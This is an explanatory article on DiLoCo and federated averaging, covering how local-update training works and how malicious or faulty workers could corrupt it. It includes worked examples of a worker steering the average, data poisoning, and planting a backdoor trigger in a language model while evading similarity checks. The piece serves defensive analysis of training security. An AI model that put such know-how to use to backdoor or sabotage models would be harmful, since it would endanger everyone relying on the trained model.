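# DiLoCo, federated averaging and the security of training with many local steps

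## How training with infrequent synchronization works, and who might cheat

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a method for training one language model on several groups of machines that have only slow connections between them. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) had each group train its own copy of the model for 500 steps before the groups combined their results. The method is a variant of federated averaging, an older algorithm for training a model on data that stays on many separate devices. Both methods add whatever a participant sends to the shared model, so a participant who sends a harmful change, on purpose or because of a broken chip, alters the model for everyone.

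### Gradients, steps and data-parallel training

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. An optimizer is a rule that uses the gradient to change the weights, and each application of the rule is an optimizer step. The simplest rule, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight.

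Training a large model on one machine would take far too long, so developers copy the model onto many workers and divide the text among them. In ordinary data-parallel training, each worker computes a gradient on its share of the text, the workers average their gradients, and every copy takes the same step, so the copies stay identical. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models this way, on groups of 8,960 chips in several data centers, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

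In this arrangement, the workers must exchange data about as large as the model at every step, and they all wait for the slowest. Delays add up over long distances. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that data in optical fiber travels at only two-thirds of the speed of light, while the chips need to update one another several times a second.

DiLoCo is a form of local-update training, in which each worker takes H steps on its own copy of the model before any communication. One round consists of every worker's H local steps and the synchronization that follows.

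### One round with a single weight

A model with one weight is enough to illustrate the procedure. The numbers are invented, and the local steps are plain gradient descent without random sampling.

Workers A, B and C start from the shared weight θ = 10. The value of θ that best fits each worker's data is 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. A worker's loss is half the squared distance between θ and its best value, so its gradient is θ minus that value. The inner learning rate γ is 0.5, and each worker takes H = 2 local steps. Worker A's first gradient is 10 − 2 = 8, which lowers its weight by 0.5 × 8 = 4, to 6. Its second gradient is 6 − 2 = 4, which lowers the weight by 2, to 4.

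| Worker | Best value for its data | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Pseudo-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The last column shows what each worker submits, which is its weight at the start of the round minus its weight at the end. Douillard and colleagues call this the outer gradient. It is more commonly called a pseudo-gradient, because the outer optimizer, the rule that updates the shared weight, treats it as if it were a gradient. The average of the three is 4.5. With an outer learning rate η of 1, the new shared weight is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, which is also the plain average of the three final weights. With η = 0.8, it would be 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. All three workers then copy the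 new weight and begin the next round.

Two steps of data-parallel training from the same start also end at 5.5. The average gradient is 6 at the first step, which takes the weight to 7, and 3 at the second, which takes it to 5.5. The two methods agree here only because the three losses have the same curvature. In a real network the curvature varies and AdamW adapts differently on each worker, so many local steps generally produce different weights than the same number of synchronized steps. When H = 1 and the inner and outer optimizers are both plain gradient descent, the two methods give the same result for any model.

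Three terms describe how honest workers come to differ. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the first two a precise form:

- Gradient noise is the variation between gradients that comes from drawing training examples at random; σ² bounds its variance. The example above has none.
- Heterogeneity is the lasting difference between workers' gradients that comes from their having different data; ζ² bounds the average squared distance between an honest worker's expected gradient and the mean over all honest workers. In the example that average is 8/3 at every value of θ.
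- Drift is the spreading apart of the workers' weights during the local steps, here from 10 for everyone to 4, 5.5 and 7.

### Who the workers may be

All the workers may be sites of one company. Power, cooling and floor space limit how many chips one site can hold. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell building networks to join data centers across regions. Google DeepMind (2026) used an asynchronous descendant of DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

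No site in such a run has a motive to cheat, but an intruder or a disloyal employee might control one. Silent data corruption, which *TrainSDC* (2026) defines as a wrong result from faulty hardware with no error signal, can also look like an attack. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits inside the matrix multiplications of small language models on one graphics processor. The size of the gradient stayed near 2 in most runs, but some faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Any inspection would catch a submission like that. Other faults are much harder to notice, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes many cases in which the training loss looked normal despite the corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied defective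 machines from a production fleet and found that the errors within a single step were small relative to the true gradient. Even so, a few of the machines produced loss spikes during fine-tuning that in some cases ruined the weights.

During Google's Gemini 2.5 run, the system repeated about 0.25% of steps because some measurement looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats exposed real hardware corruption. That is about one step in 6,700. If corrupted steps occurred independently at the same rate in a run with H = 500, about 7% of rounds would contain at least one somewhere in the fleet. Faults cluster on failing chips, so the true share of affected rounds would probably be lower. A site can also repeat its own suspicious steps, whatever the value of H. Unlike an attacker, a broken chip does not adjust its errors to stay below a detection threshold.

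Some designs already limit the damage from hardware that stops or falls behind. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a system that leaves the missing group out of the average while the remaining groups carry on. The system still includes a group in the average if it reports on time with wrong weights.

The workers may instead belong to members of a consortium, who know one another but do not control one another's machines. The nearest existing examples are runs that admit only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In INTELLECT-1, up to 14 nodes trained a 10-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo at H = 100. In Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, workers communicate at every step, so it is outside the local-update family. An approved list deters open sabotage because the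 organizers know whom to expel. It is less effective against an outsider who breaks into a member's systems, or a member who wants a small hidden advantage in the finished model.

Finally, the workers may be strangers on the internet. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained in a run that anyone with enough hardware could join. The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct participants over the run, with an average of about 17 contributing to each round of 30 local steps. One malicious contributor among 17 supplies about 6% of the submissions, and an organization with enough processors could presumably register under several names and supply more. The run also paid rewards through a blockchain, which gives even participants with no interest in the model a reason to cheat. They can collect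 the reward without doing the training, for example by copying somebody else's submission.

### The threat model

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether it is malicious or faulty. The term comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the usual setting, at most b of the k workers are malicious, and each of these may replace its pseudo-gradient with an arbitrary vector. The server knows an upper bound on b but not which workers are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) allows the set of malicious workers to change from one iteration to the next.

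Allouah and colleagues require b to be less than half of the total. If the honest and dishonest groups were the same size, each could submit consistent updates, and no rule based only on the submissions could identify the honest group. Robustness is possible when b is below half, but a plain average does not provide it, because one dishonest worker can choose the result exactly. Suppose worker C in the example wants the shared weight to rise to 13. A and B honestly submit 6 and 4.5. C submits −19.5, so the average is −3 and the new weight is 10 − (−3) = 13.

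C could make that calculation only because it knew what the others would send. How much an attacker sees depends on the setting, and papers on defenses usually assume that it sees a lot. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the malicious workers collude freely, know the server's algorithm and observe every message between the server and the honest workers. The attacker in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) also knows all the workers' data. Such strong assumptions are useful in a proof, because a defense that works against this attacker also works against a weaker one, but they are less useful for judging how dangerous an attack would be in practice.

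An intruder at one company site would normally see only that site's data and the shared weights, but could still infer something about what the other sites sent. When the weight moves from 10 to 5.5 with η = 1, an intruder at worker C can infer that the three workers' pseudo-gradients averaged 4.5 and so totaled 13.5. Subtracting C's own 3 shows that A and B together sent 10.5. The intruder learns this a round late and cannot separate A's contribution from B's. The Covenant-72B run was much more open, because participants uploaded their pseudo-gradients to online storage at locations visible to all the others. A participant who uploaded last could in principle read the other submissions before choosing its own.

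Some attackers want to spoil the model, so that training diverges or the model makes worse predictions. Others want to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and they need the model to work well otherwise so that nobody looks for it. Allouah and colleagues count an algorithm as resilient if it reaches a point where the gradient of the honest workers' average loss is small. This condition rules out some kinds of sabotage, but a backdoored model can still meet it, because the honest workers' data may never contain the trigger.

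Data poisoning is a more restricted attack than sending an arbitrary vector. The poisoner corrupts the training examples but then follows the training algorithm, so it can submit only what training on some set of examples would produce. Suppose C alters its data so that the best value becomes 14 instead of 6. Its two steps now take the weight from 10 to 12 and then to 13, so its pseudo-gradient is −3 and the new shared weight is 7.5 instead of 5.5. Anyone who repeats C's steps on C's data will also get −3, so this check would catch the invented value of −19.5 but not the poisoning. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that arbitrary updates harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoning does. Poisoning is still easier to carry out, because it requires access only to the data and not to the machines.

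### What the number of local steps might change

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues ran 64,000 steps as 128 rounds of 500. Under data-parallel training, a malicious worker would have had 64,000 gradients to falsify, but each would have covered a single step and could have been compared immediately with the other workers' gradients. Under DiLoCo, the worker submits 128 updates, each the net result of 500 steps that no other worker saw.

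It is not obvious which of the two an attacker should prefer. In the one-weight example, the gap between A's and C's honest pseudo-gradients is 2 after one local step and 3 after two, and it approaches 4 as H grows, so a wider range of false values would fall between the honest ones. But the average pseudo-gradient grows in the same proportion, so the gap relative to the average stays the same. Gradient noise and uneven curvature, which the example leaves out, could favor either choice. We therefore need to ask both whether a larger H increases what an attacker can do to the model and whether it makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart.

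## From federated averaging to DiLoCo

DiLoCo's long rounds come from federated learning, which began with federated averaging. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers moved the method from mobile phones to data centers, where a run has far fewer workers and each worker has more influence. They also replaced the plain average with an outer optimizer.

### From phones to data centers

McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging (FedAvg) in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017) to train a model on a network of mobile devices while keeping each device's data private. In each round, the devices take several local steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on randomly drawn examples. A server then averages their new weights without ever receiving the examples themselves.

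Other researchers adopted the procedure for reasons unrelated to privacy. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2019) treats it as a way to reduce communication between machines. Douillard and colleagues had the same aim in their DiLoCo paper, which also reviews this history. Lin and colleagues (2020) used local steps to help models trained with large batches perform better on new examples.

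In FedAvg, the average replaces the shared weights and nothing else carries over to the next round. *SlowMo* (Wang et al., 2020) added momentum at the synchronization. The server keeps a decaying sum of past movements and adds part of it to the current one. FedMom (Huo et al., 2020) used a variant called Nesterov momentum, which makes it the closest predecessor of DiLoCo. Huo and colleagues tested it on a much smaller problem than DiLoCo's, a one-layer recurrent language model with two workers that synchronized every 20 steps.

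*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi et al., 2021) puts such methods into a common form called FedOpt. The server passes the average pseudo-gradient to an outer optimizer. The operator can choose any optimizer for this step, including Adam, from which AdamW derives.

Ortiz and colleagues (2021) tested local SGD on a large image-classification task. It performed poorly with 16 or more workers, or without a period of ordinary training first, even with rounds as short as 8 steps. Several groups had also applied local SGD to language models by then, but without an outer optimizer.

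Douillard and colleagues kept the structure of FedOpt but used AdamW instead of SGD for the local steps, and ran hundreds of steps per round where most earlier work had used 20 or fewer. They also trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### The algorithm

DiLoCo starts with initial weights θ₀, k workers and k shards (portions) of the training data, one per worker. It then runs T rounds. Below, θᵢ(h) stands for worker i's weights after h local steps in the current round t.

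1. Each worker copies the shared weights: θᵢ(0) = θₜ₋₁.
2. Worker i draws a batch of text from its own shard and computes gᵢ(h), the gradient of the loss on that batch at its current weights θᵢ(h − 1).
3. The inner optimizer changes the worker's copy: θᵢ(h) = AdamW(θᵢ(h − 1), gᵢ(h)). The worker repeats steps 2 and 3 for h = 1, 2, …, H without communicating.
4. The worker computes its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θₜ₋₁ − θᵢ(H).
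5. The server averages the pseudo-gradients: Δ̄ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
6. The outer optimizer produces the new shared weights: θₜ = OuterOpt(θₜ₋₁, Δ̄).

Over the whole run, each worker takes N = T × H local steps. In the 2023 experiments, the workers communicated every few minutes.

In step 3, AdamW keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average s of their squares. Leaving aside some corrections, it subtracts γ × m / √s from the weight at each step and also shrinks all weights slightly toward zero. Dividing by √s largely cancels the scale of the gradients, so if every gradient were ten times larger, the steps would be about the same size.

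Each worker keeps its own m and s from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues also tried synchronizing these averages, but this tripled the amount of data sent and brought no significant improvement. In the standard algorithm, the server therefore never receives the inner optimizer's state. Repeating a worker's local steps exactly requires that state as well as the starting weights and the data.

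The outer optimizer in step 6 is Nesterov momentum. In the form that common software libraries use, it keeps a vector v, which starts at zero, and makes two calculations per round:

v ← μv + Δ̄

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η(Δ̄ + μv)

Douillard and colleagues used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. In the one-weight example, the first average is 4.5, so v becomes 4.5 and the shared weight moves by 0.7 × (4.5 + 0.9 × 4.5) = 5.985, from 10 to 4.015. The best shared value is 4, so the honest workers' pseudo-gradients nearly cancel in the second round and average about 0.01. But the weight moves by another 2.57, to about 1.45, because v still contains most of the first round's movement. v would carry a harmful update forward in the same way.

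### Older methods as special cases

Several earlier methods are special cases of these steps. If the outer optimizer is plain SGD, step 6 becomes θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηΔ̄. With η = 1, this gives the average of the workers' final weights, as in the one-weight example. If the workers also use SGD for their local steps, the method is the original FedAvg.

The match with data-parallel training at H = 1 also follows from the formulas. With SGD as the inner optimizer, worker i's pseudo-gradient is γgᵢ(1). All the workers compute their gradients at the same weights, so Δ̄ is γ times the gradient of one large batch combining their batches. If the outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, the result is data-parallel training with that momentum.

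With SGD and larger H, the pseudo-gradient is γ times the sum of the worker's H gradients. After the first step, the worker computes each gradient at weights that only it has. With AdamW, the pseudo-gradient no longer equals γ times this sum, because the optimizer rescales each gradient's contribution. A server can therefore compute the worker's final weights from a DiLoCo pseudo-gradient, but it cannot recover the individual gradients.

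At the other extreme, the whole run can be a single round, in which the workers train separately and the server averages their finished models once. This is called model souping. For a total of N steps, H can therefore range from 1 (data-parallel training) to N (souping). With souping, a malicious worker can falsify only one submission, but the honest workers have no later round in which to undo the damage.

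Averaging works even after long rounds, which may be surprising because a neural network's loss is not convex and the midpoint between two good sets of weights could be a very bad model. Douillard and colleagues took encouragement from research on linear mode connectivity, which studies the models on a straight line between two trained networks. Researchers had found that copies trained separately from the same pretrained model can often be averaged without a large increase in loss. DiLoCo starts all the workers from the same weights in every round, so they have only H steps to move apart.

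### What the 2023 experiments showed

The main experiment trained a transformer with 150 million parameters (weights) on C4, a collection of text from the web. Douillard and colleagues first trained the model for 24,000 ordinary steps, then compared several ways of continuing for another 64,000. DiLoCo used eight workers and H = 500.

They measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The table's counts of updates sent follow from the formulas in their paper.

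| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Training time | Compute and data | Updates sent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8 times larger | 1× | 8× | 512,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers, H = 500 | 1× | 8× | 1,024 | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo's perplexity was about 2% lower than that of data-parallel training with the same compute, and the workers sent 500 times fewer updates. Eight workers still used the data less efficiently than one worker that took all the steps in sequence (last row).

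The comparison with data-parallel training may overstate DiLoCo's advantage. Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimizer but left the inner settings unchanged, and they list only one inner learning rate, although a batch eight times larger often works better with a higher one. They also found that a single worker improved when it applied DiLoCo's outer optimizer to its own movement every 500 steps. Some of the advantage in the table could therefore come from the outer optimizer rather than from dividing the work. The result still shows that 500 local steps did no obvious harm at this scale, a finding that later runs depended on.

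Perplexity changed little over a wide range of round lengths. Douillard and colleagues tried values of H between 50 and 2,000. At H = 1,000 the perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, although the workers communicated 20 times less often. Synchronizing more often than every 500 steps brought diminishing returns. An operator who wants shorter rounds for security reasons would lose little model quality and might gain some, but the workers would have to communicate more often.

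The division of the data also had little effect on the final perplexity. In most of the experiments, the shards differed in content because the researchers had clustered the training text by how a pretrained model represented it. With eight workers, the perplexity was 15.02 for these shards and 15.08 for random ones. Random shards led to faster progress early in training, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The clustered shards worked as well even though their pseudo-gradients were much less alike, so a server could not assume that an unusual submission was a bad one.

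Adding workers brought diminishing returns. On the clustered shards, the perplexity was 15.18 with 4 workers, 15.02 with 8, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Each worker took the same number of steps in all four runs, so the run with 64 workers used eight times as much compute as the run with 8 but lowered perplexity by only 0.06. This gives operators a reason to build a few large workers instead of many small ones. But in a plain average, one malicious worker supplies 12.5% of the update when there are 8 workers, compared with 1.6% when there are 64.

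To imitate unreliable networks, Douillard and colleagues discarded each worker's submission at random with a fixed probability. A worker whose submission was discarded continued from its own weights instead of the shared ones. Even when they discarded half of all submissions from the clustered shards, the final perplexity rose by only 2.1%, though it spiked temporarily more often during training. A server defending against attacks could therefore presumably reject a suspicious submission now and then without making the model much worse. If it rejected the same honest worker every time, however, the shared model would learn nothing from that worker's shard.

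The choice of outer optimizer made a clear difference. The researchers tuned each candidate separately, and both plain SGD and Adam did poorly. Adam was unstable until they increased a constant that limits its step size. Nesterov momentum with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 gave the best results, and they used it throughout. An operator worried that momentum would prolong an attack could return to the plain average of FedAvg, but these results suggest the model would be noticeably worse.

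These experiments all used small models. The largest had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading models at the time. The benefit of eight workers over one grew from 4.3% at 60 million parameters to about 7.5% at both 150 and 400 million. Douillard and colleagues suspected that DiLoCo would do even better with larger models, because averaging would cause less interference between the copies, but they did not test this.

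### From 400 million parameters to 12 billion

Charles and colleagues (2025) studied the question using scaling laws for DiLoCo. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller training runs, that predicts how performance will change with model size and the amount of data. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google team reports similar results, with performance improving predictably as model size, batch size and the number of training tokens increased.

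That team compared its version of DiLoCo with data-parallel training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight workers, and found similar benchmark results at every size. The most detailed comparison was on a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Without simulated hardware failures, DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, while data-parallel training averaged 70.1 and 58.7. Differences this small could easily be noise. Scores were also close in two smaller tests on mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token.

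These figures support the 2023 hypothesis to the extent that DiLoCo did not fall behind as models grew. They do not directly test the original algorithm, because the workers in the newer system run asynchronously and send the model in pieces, and the server combines their pseudo-gradients with a modified averaging rule.

The largest of Google's runs with published details is the 12-billion-parameter model trained across four U.S. regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the research, reports that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the model takes up 24 gigabytes, which would take 96 seconds to send over a fully used link of 2 gigabits per second and 38 seconds at 5 gigabits per second. Workers that exchanged this much at every step would therefore spend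 most of their time waiting. The announcement gives no separate benchmark scores for this model, so the run is better evidence about speed than about quality.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, describes a larger experiment in which developers used a DiLoCo variant called DiLoCoX to train a model of 107 billion parameters over links of 1 gigabit per second. Sending a 16-bit copy of the model over one such link would take almost half an hour. The developers report a 357-fold speedup over basic data-parallel training with negligible loss of quality. However, they emulated the slow links in software and trained the model only partially, so its final quality remains unknown. Covenant-72B is smaller but was trained to completion.

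As the models grew, the rounds became shorter, from 500 steps in 2023 to 100 for INTELLECT-1 and 30 for Covenant-72B. The Google team's experiments in 2026 used H = 24, with each piece of the model on its own schedule. These projects differed in their hardware and in how they reduced the data they sent, so the figures do not establish that large models need short rounds. But an attack or defense tested with a few dozen local steps is closer to recent practice than the original 500 would suggest.

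### How DiLoCo differs from federated learning on phones

Much of the research on malicious workers assumes a setting like the one McMahan and colleagues had in mind, with a server and a large population of phones. Some of its conclusions apply to DiLoCo because DiLoCo uses the same basic procedure as federated averaging, but others depend on circumstances that DiLoCo changes.

Control over the data is probably the most important of these. A phone trains on private messages or photographs that the server must not see, so the server cannot compute what an honest update from that phone would have been. In DiLoCo, the organizer usually assigns the shards and keeps copies, so it can repeat a worker's local steps, or give two workers the same shard and compare their updates.

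Assigning shards also prevents a simpler form of cheating, in which a malicious worker gains influence by exaggerating how much data it has. When the shards differed in content, Douillard and colleagues weighted each pseudo-gradient by the number of examples in the worker's shard, because with 64 workers some shards were much larger than others. An organizer that made the shards knows these numbers, but if the data is private, a server that uses such weights has to rely on each worker's own count. This would be the case in a DiLoCo run among hospitals or companies that refused to share their data.

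Repeated participation can help both the server and an attacker. In DiLoCo's main 2023 experiment, the same eight workers submitted an update in each of 128 rounds. A server could compare each worker's latest update with its earlier ones, which is hardly possible with a phone that seldom participates. But an attacker could spread a change over many rounds, keeping each update close to what an honest worker would send.

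The entries for phones in the following table describe the typical case, and individual systems vary.

| Feature | Federated learning on phones | DiLoCo and its successors | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | Large, with a small share for each phone | 8 in the main 2023 experiment and in Google's 2026 comparisons | One malicious worker has a much larger share of the average |
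| Local steps per round (H) | Limited by the data and battery of a phone | 500 in the main 2023 experiment, 24 to 100 in later runs on larger models | Each submission combines many steps that the server did not observe |
| Model size | Small enough to train on a phone | 60 to 400 million parameters in 2023, 12 billion and more since | Storing, comparing and recomputing submissions costs more |
| Training data | Private to each phone | Usually assigned by the organizer | The organizer can check a worker's steps against known data |
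| Inner optimizer | Usually SGD | AdamW, whose running averages stay with the worker | An exact check also needs the optimizer's state |
| Outer optimizer | Plain average in FedAvg, momentum or Adam in later methods | Nesterov momentum with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 in 2023 | One round's update continues to move the model in later rounds |
| Participation | Irregular, and often rare for any one phone | The same workers in most rounds when one organization runs them all | The server can build up a record of each worker, and an attacker can act gradually |

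## How much honest workers' updates differ from one another

A server that compares the workers' submissions can treat one as suspicious only if it differs from the others by more than honest submissions usually do. The more honest pseudo-gradients vary, the further a malicious worker can move its own while staying within the normal range, and a server that narrows the range will also reject honest submissions. Allouah and colleagues make this limit explicit in their definition of a robust aggregation rule, a replacement for the plain average that limits the influence of outlying updates. They allow such a rule an error proportional to the average squared distance between the honest updates and their mean.

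The usual measure of agreement between two pseudo-gradients is their cosine similarity. To compute it, we multiply the two vectors weight by weight, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths, so the result doesn't depend on how long the vectors are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

### Four parts of an honest pseudo-gradient

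Suppose that the workers use plain SGD for their local steps, so that a pseudo-gradient is γ times the sum of H gradients. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) writes each of these gradients as the true gradient at the worker's current weights plus random noise. If we also separate what the workers have in common from what they do not, the pseudo-gradient has four parts:

- The shared part comes from the average of the honest workers' true gradients at the starting weights. Every step adds the same vector again, so the length of this part is proportional to H.
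- The noise comes from the random choice of examples. Contributions from different steps partly cancel, so its length grows only with √H. A hundred steps produce ten times as much noise as one step.
- The data part is the lasting difference between one worker's true gradient and the average, which exists because the workers have different shards. It repeats at every step and therefore grows with H, like the shared part.
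- The curvature part is zero at the first step. After that, the worker has moved, and the gradient at its new weights differs from the gradient where it started. The workers have also drifted apart, so each computes its gradients at a different place.

The one-weight example has shared, data and curvature parts but no noise. If the gradients had stayed as they were at θ = 10, two steps would have given pseudo-gradients of 8 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. The shared part is 6, and the data parts are 2, 0 and −2. The actual pseudo-gradients were 6, 4.5 and 3, so the curvature parts are −2, −1.5 and −1. Curvature reduced the gap between A and C from 4 to 3 because each worker's steps shrank as it approached its own best value.

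### The expected similarity

If we leave out the curvature part, we can calculate the expected similarity between two honest workers' updates. Let g² be the squared length of the shared gradient. As before, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and ζ² measures heterogeneity. We assume that the noise is independent between steps and between workers, and that the data parts of different workers' updates are perpendicular on average.

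When we multiply two workers' pseudo-gradients, only the shared parts contribute to the expected result, which is γ²H²g². The expected squared length of one pseudo-gradient is γ²(H²g² + Hσ² + H²ζ²). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

expected similarity ≈ g² / (g² + σ²/H + ζ²).

The learning rate cancels, and H appears only as a divisor of σ². Longer rounds therefore average out the noise but don't change differences that come from the data. Allouah and colleagues argue similarly, treating an honest update as roughly the average of H noisy gradients, provided the step sizes are small enough to keep the workers from drifting far apart.

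The table below uses the invented values g² = 1 and σ² = 1,000. It gives typical lengths (root mean squares) in multiples of γ.

| H | Shared part | Noise | Similarity if ζ² = 0 | Data part if ζ² = 2 | Similarity if ζ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 224 | 0.05 | 71 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 500 | 707 | 0.33 | 707 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,414 | 0.67 | 2,828 | 0.29 |

When all the workers draw from the same data, similarity rises toward 1 as the rounds become longer. With ζ² = 2, it cannot exceed 0.33 at any H. The noise and the data part are equally long when H = σ²/ζ², which is 500 here, and rounds much longer than that increase similarity only slightly.

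As H grows, the noise shrinks relative to the shared part but grows in absolute length, from 224 to 1,414 in the table. A false component of a given size is therefore easier to hide in a single submission from a long round. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how much harm that component does compared with the useful movement in the same round.

Even a similarity of 0.05 would let a server detect a worker that sent random numbers instead of training, because two unrelated random vectors with 150 million entries would typically have a similarity of only about 0.0001, positive or negative. It would be much less useful against a worker that trained honestly and then added a harmful vector shorter than the noise.

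Honest workers' updates are also less similar when the group is small. The data parts of the updates sum to zero across the honest workers, so in a small group they point slightly against one another instead of being perpendicular. With eight honest workers, this lowers the similarity at H = 500 and ζ² = 2 from 0.20 to 0.14.

Adding workers can also increase the noise. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out that if the total batch stays fixed, each worker gets a smaller share, and the variance of its gradient rises in proportion to the number of workers. If σ² = 1,000 describes a run with 8 workers, dividing the same batch among 64 would raise it to 8,000. At H = 500, the similarity between workers with the same kind of data would fall from 0.33 to 0.06.

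### What the formula leaves out

The noise grows in proportion to √H only if it is uncorrelated from one step to the next. Belilovsky and colleagues give the covariance of a worker's total movement during a round as the sum of the covariances of the individual steps plus a term for every pair of different steps. AdamW tends to make these pair terms positive, because its running average carries each gradient into several later steps. The noise then grows faster than √H, at least until the round is long compared with the span of that average.

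Curvature can have the opposite effect. Suppose we add noise with variance σ² to every gradient in the one-weight example, where each step removes half of any earlier disturbance. The shared movement is the pseudo-gradient averaged over A, B and C's data. Its square, divided by the noise variance of a single worker's pseudo-gradient, is 36/σ² after one step and 64.8/σ² after two. Without curvature, the second figure would be 72/σ². With curvature, the ratio never exceeds 108/σ², however many steps the worker takes, while the simple formula would reach that value after three. Once a worker has nearly finished moving in some direction, further steps no longer make its submission more informative.

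In other cases, small disturbances grow. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) analyzes quadratic losses with random coefficients and finds that more local steps eventually make training of the shared model more stable if the batch size of those steps is above a certain threshold, but less stable if it is below. Averaging over more workers helps, but the number needed for stability can grow exponentially with H. Because averaging k independent workers divides the noise variance by k, a need for exponentially many workers suggests that the noise in those cases grows much faster than √H, though the result itself is about stability rather than how much workers' updates differ.

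AdamW's rescaling causes a further difference that does not depend on drift. If we ignore the optimizer's memory, AdamW moves a weight by γ against its gradient, whatever the gradient's size. If two workers compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight, the average gradient in data-parallel training is 1, and both copies move by γ in the same direction. In DiLoCo, the workers move by γ in opposite directions, and their pseudo-gradients average zero. The effect is weaker when the optimizer has a long memory of past gradients, because one new gradient changes the scaling only a little.

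Belilovsky and colleagues tested how much this matters by setting H = 1, so that workers could not drift apart within a round. They trained a model with 178 million parameters on a fixed number of tokens and replaced the outer optimizer with plain averaging. With AdamW, the final loss rose from 2.880 under data-parallel training to 2.932 with 8 workers and 3.157 with 64. At H = 30, with Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer, the corresponding losses were 2.952 and 3.208. The two sets of runs differ in more than H, so the gap between their losses does not isolate the effect of drift. Still, most of the increase appeared with a single local step. Shortening the rounds to make honest workers agree more closely would therefore not remove this source of disagreement.

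### What experiments have measured

The original DiLoCo paper contains the most direct test of how similarity depends on H. Douillard and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity between the pseudo-gradients of eight workers at H = 250, 500 and 1,000. Similarity rose with H, both for random shards and for shards that differed in content, even though workers that train alone for longer have more time to drift. The researchers suspect that longer training averages out the noise and leaves a common direction, though they add that this probably holds only up to some number of steps. The simple formula also implies this when noise accounts for much of the spread.

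The division of the data had a large effect on how similar the workers' updates were. Similarity was lower with clustered shards than with random ones, and it varied far more among the workers, while random shards produced almost no variation. Using eight clustered shards instead of four lowered the similarity further, presumably because a finer division makes each shard more distinctive.

Douillard and colleagues also found that, on clustered shards, the length of the averaged pseudo-gradient was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers. Vectors of equal length behave this way when they are nearly perpendicular. Doubling the number of workers from four to eight would shorten the average by 29% if the vectors were perpendicular, but by only about 13% if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.2. This suggests that the updates from honest workers with clustered shards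 had little in common, although their average still trained a good model.

An organizer that assigns the data can avoid much of this variation by giving workers random shards. This would worsen final perplexity only slightly, and the server would have a narrower range of honest updates to compare against.

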